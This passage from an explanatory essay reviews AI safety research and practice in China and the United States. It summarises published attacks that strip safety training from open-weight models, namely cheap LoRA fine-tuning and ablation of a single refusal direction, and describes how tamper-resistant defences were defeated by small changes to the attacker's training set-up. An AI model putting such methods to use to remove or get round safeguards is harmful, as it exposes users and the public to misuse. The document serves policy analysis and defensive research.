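Removing those protections is cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) describe retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Their technique keeps the cost down by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

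Some attacks don't need training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open models, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models. In each, they found a single pattern of internal activity that made the model refuse. When they prevented a model from producing that pattern, it stopped refusing most harmful requests and otherwise worked almost normally.

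Preference training and constitutional AI mainly teach a model when to refuse and leave the dangerous knowledge in place, so they are poorly suited to stopping a determined attacker who has the parameters. They do help with accidents, and with the many users who never try to remove a safeguard.

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat defences of this kind, so a developer that relied on the first paper alone would have overestimated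 how well its model was protected.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about biological threats. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

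With filtering, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so a company can't add it to a finished model after reading a paper.

At least one Chinese company, Tencent, limited the cybersecurity material in its Hy4 model's training data to reduce the risk of misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). This kind of safeguard is particularly useful when a model's parameters are released, as Tencent announced it would do with Hy4. It isn't clear whether the company took the idea from published research or how well the safeguard withstands retraining.

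Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because the knowledge needed to find a flaw in a program overlaps with the knowledge needed to write good code, which many customers want. Tencent may therefore have given up some commercial value. Moonshot made a similar choice when it reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Thorbecke reports. Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed, and a company that does this can use all the published methods that depend on filters and monitoring.

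Developers can also release filters for others to run. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that label text in 119 languages as safe, unsafe or controversial. Such filters help businesses that want to use an open model responsibly, but an attacker will leave them out.

Many such businesses are American. Maxwell (2026) mentions in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. Publishing practical guidance on guardrails could therefore protect people in the United States even if no Chinese developer read it.

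### Safety research from China

China also produces a growing amount of safety research that American developers can use for free. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The government-supported Shanghai AI Lab helped write roughly one paper in ten.

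Comparing two single months gives a rough measure of growth, and a count of papers does not measure their quality. Because a large share of the groups are at universities, Chinese developers may not use the findings. A company in Hangzhou has to adopt a method from a Beijing university much as it would one from California, although the shared language and personal contacts probably help.

Some of this work extends methods that China adopted from the United States. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, proposed that people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a person giving a single preference may trade one for the other without saying so. Its system trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. Being more helpful therefore can't make up for a harmful answer, as it could with DeepSeek's combined score.

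The same Chinese university group built on research that began in the United States to produce BeaverTails, a set of more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for harm. Researchers elsewhere have used it to study safeguards for open models. For example, *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Dalhousie University in Canada, used it both to attack models with harmful training and to test a defence.

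Chinese institutions also publish frameworks and run regular tests. In 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab released a framework for managing the most serious risks, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run safety evaluations since April 2024. Its 2026 tests cover coding models, agents and AI smartphones, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

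A lack of money may hold back independent work. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". EconoTimes reports that foreign non-profits can fund activities there only if they register an office or work through a Chinese partner, so an American foundation can't easily fill the gap. Nobody has published a figure for how much money independent safety groups in China receive.

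Some research also passes between the countries through personal contact. In October 2026 Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell reports that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. The Americans especially wanted to know whether China would slow AI development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

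These meetings are a modest substitute for the contact between engineers that SEMATECH's members valued. Concordia can explain Chinese research, but it can't pass on what DeepSeek's staff learned by training a leading model because it doesn't build such models itself. Its advantage as a go-between is that it can talk to OpenAI and test DeepSeek's models without competing with either company.

### Free use or lack of use

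Chinese developers have benefited from safety research they didn't fund. But the two methods they used most openly, preference training and constitutional AI, came from individual laboratories before the Frontier Model Forum existed, so the spread of these methods to China did not cause the Forum to lose any members.

American officials complain mostly about Chinese developers extracting abilities from American models, which withholding safety papers would not prevent. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities obtained this way.

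The larger problem is that these developers leave much of the published safety research unused. The best-documented cases of adoption are methods that also improved the product, while testing before release and resistance to known jailbreaks lagged far behind what published methods made possible. These safeguards take time or make a model refuse more often, and few customers pay extra for them. Risk compensation can't explain the weak results, because a developer has to adopt a safeguard before it can respond by taking more risk.

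The events of autumn 2026 suggest this can change quickly. Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot all took new safety measures without joining an American consortium. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek relied partly on tests that American researchers had published, so publishing them helped once a Chinese company wanted to know how safe its model was.
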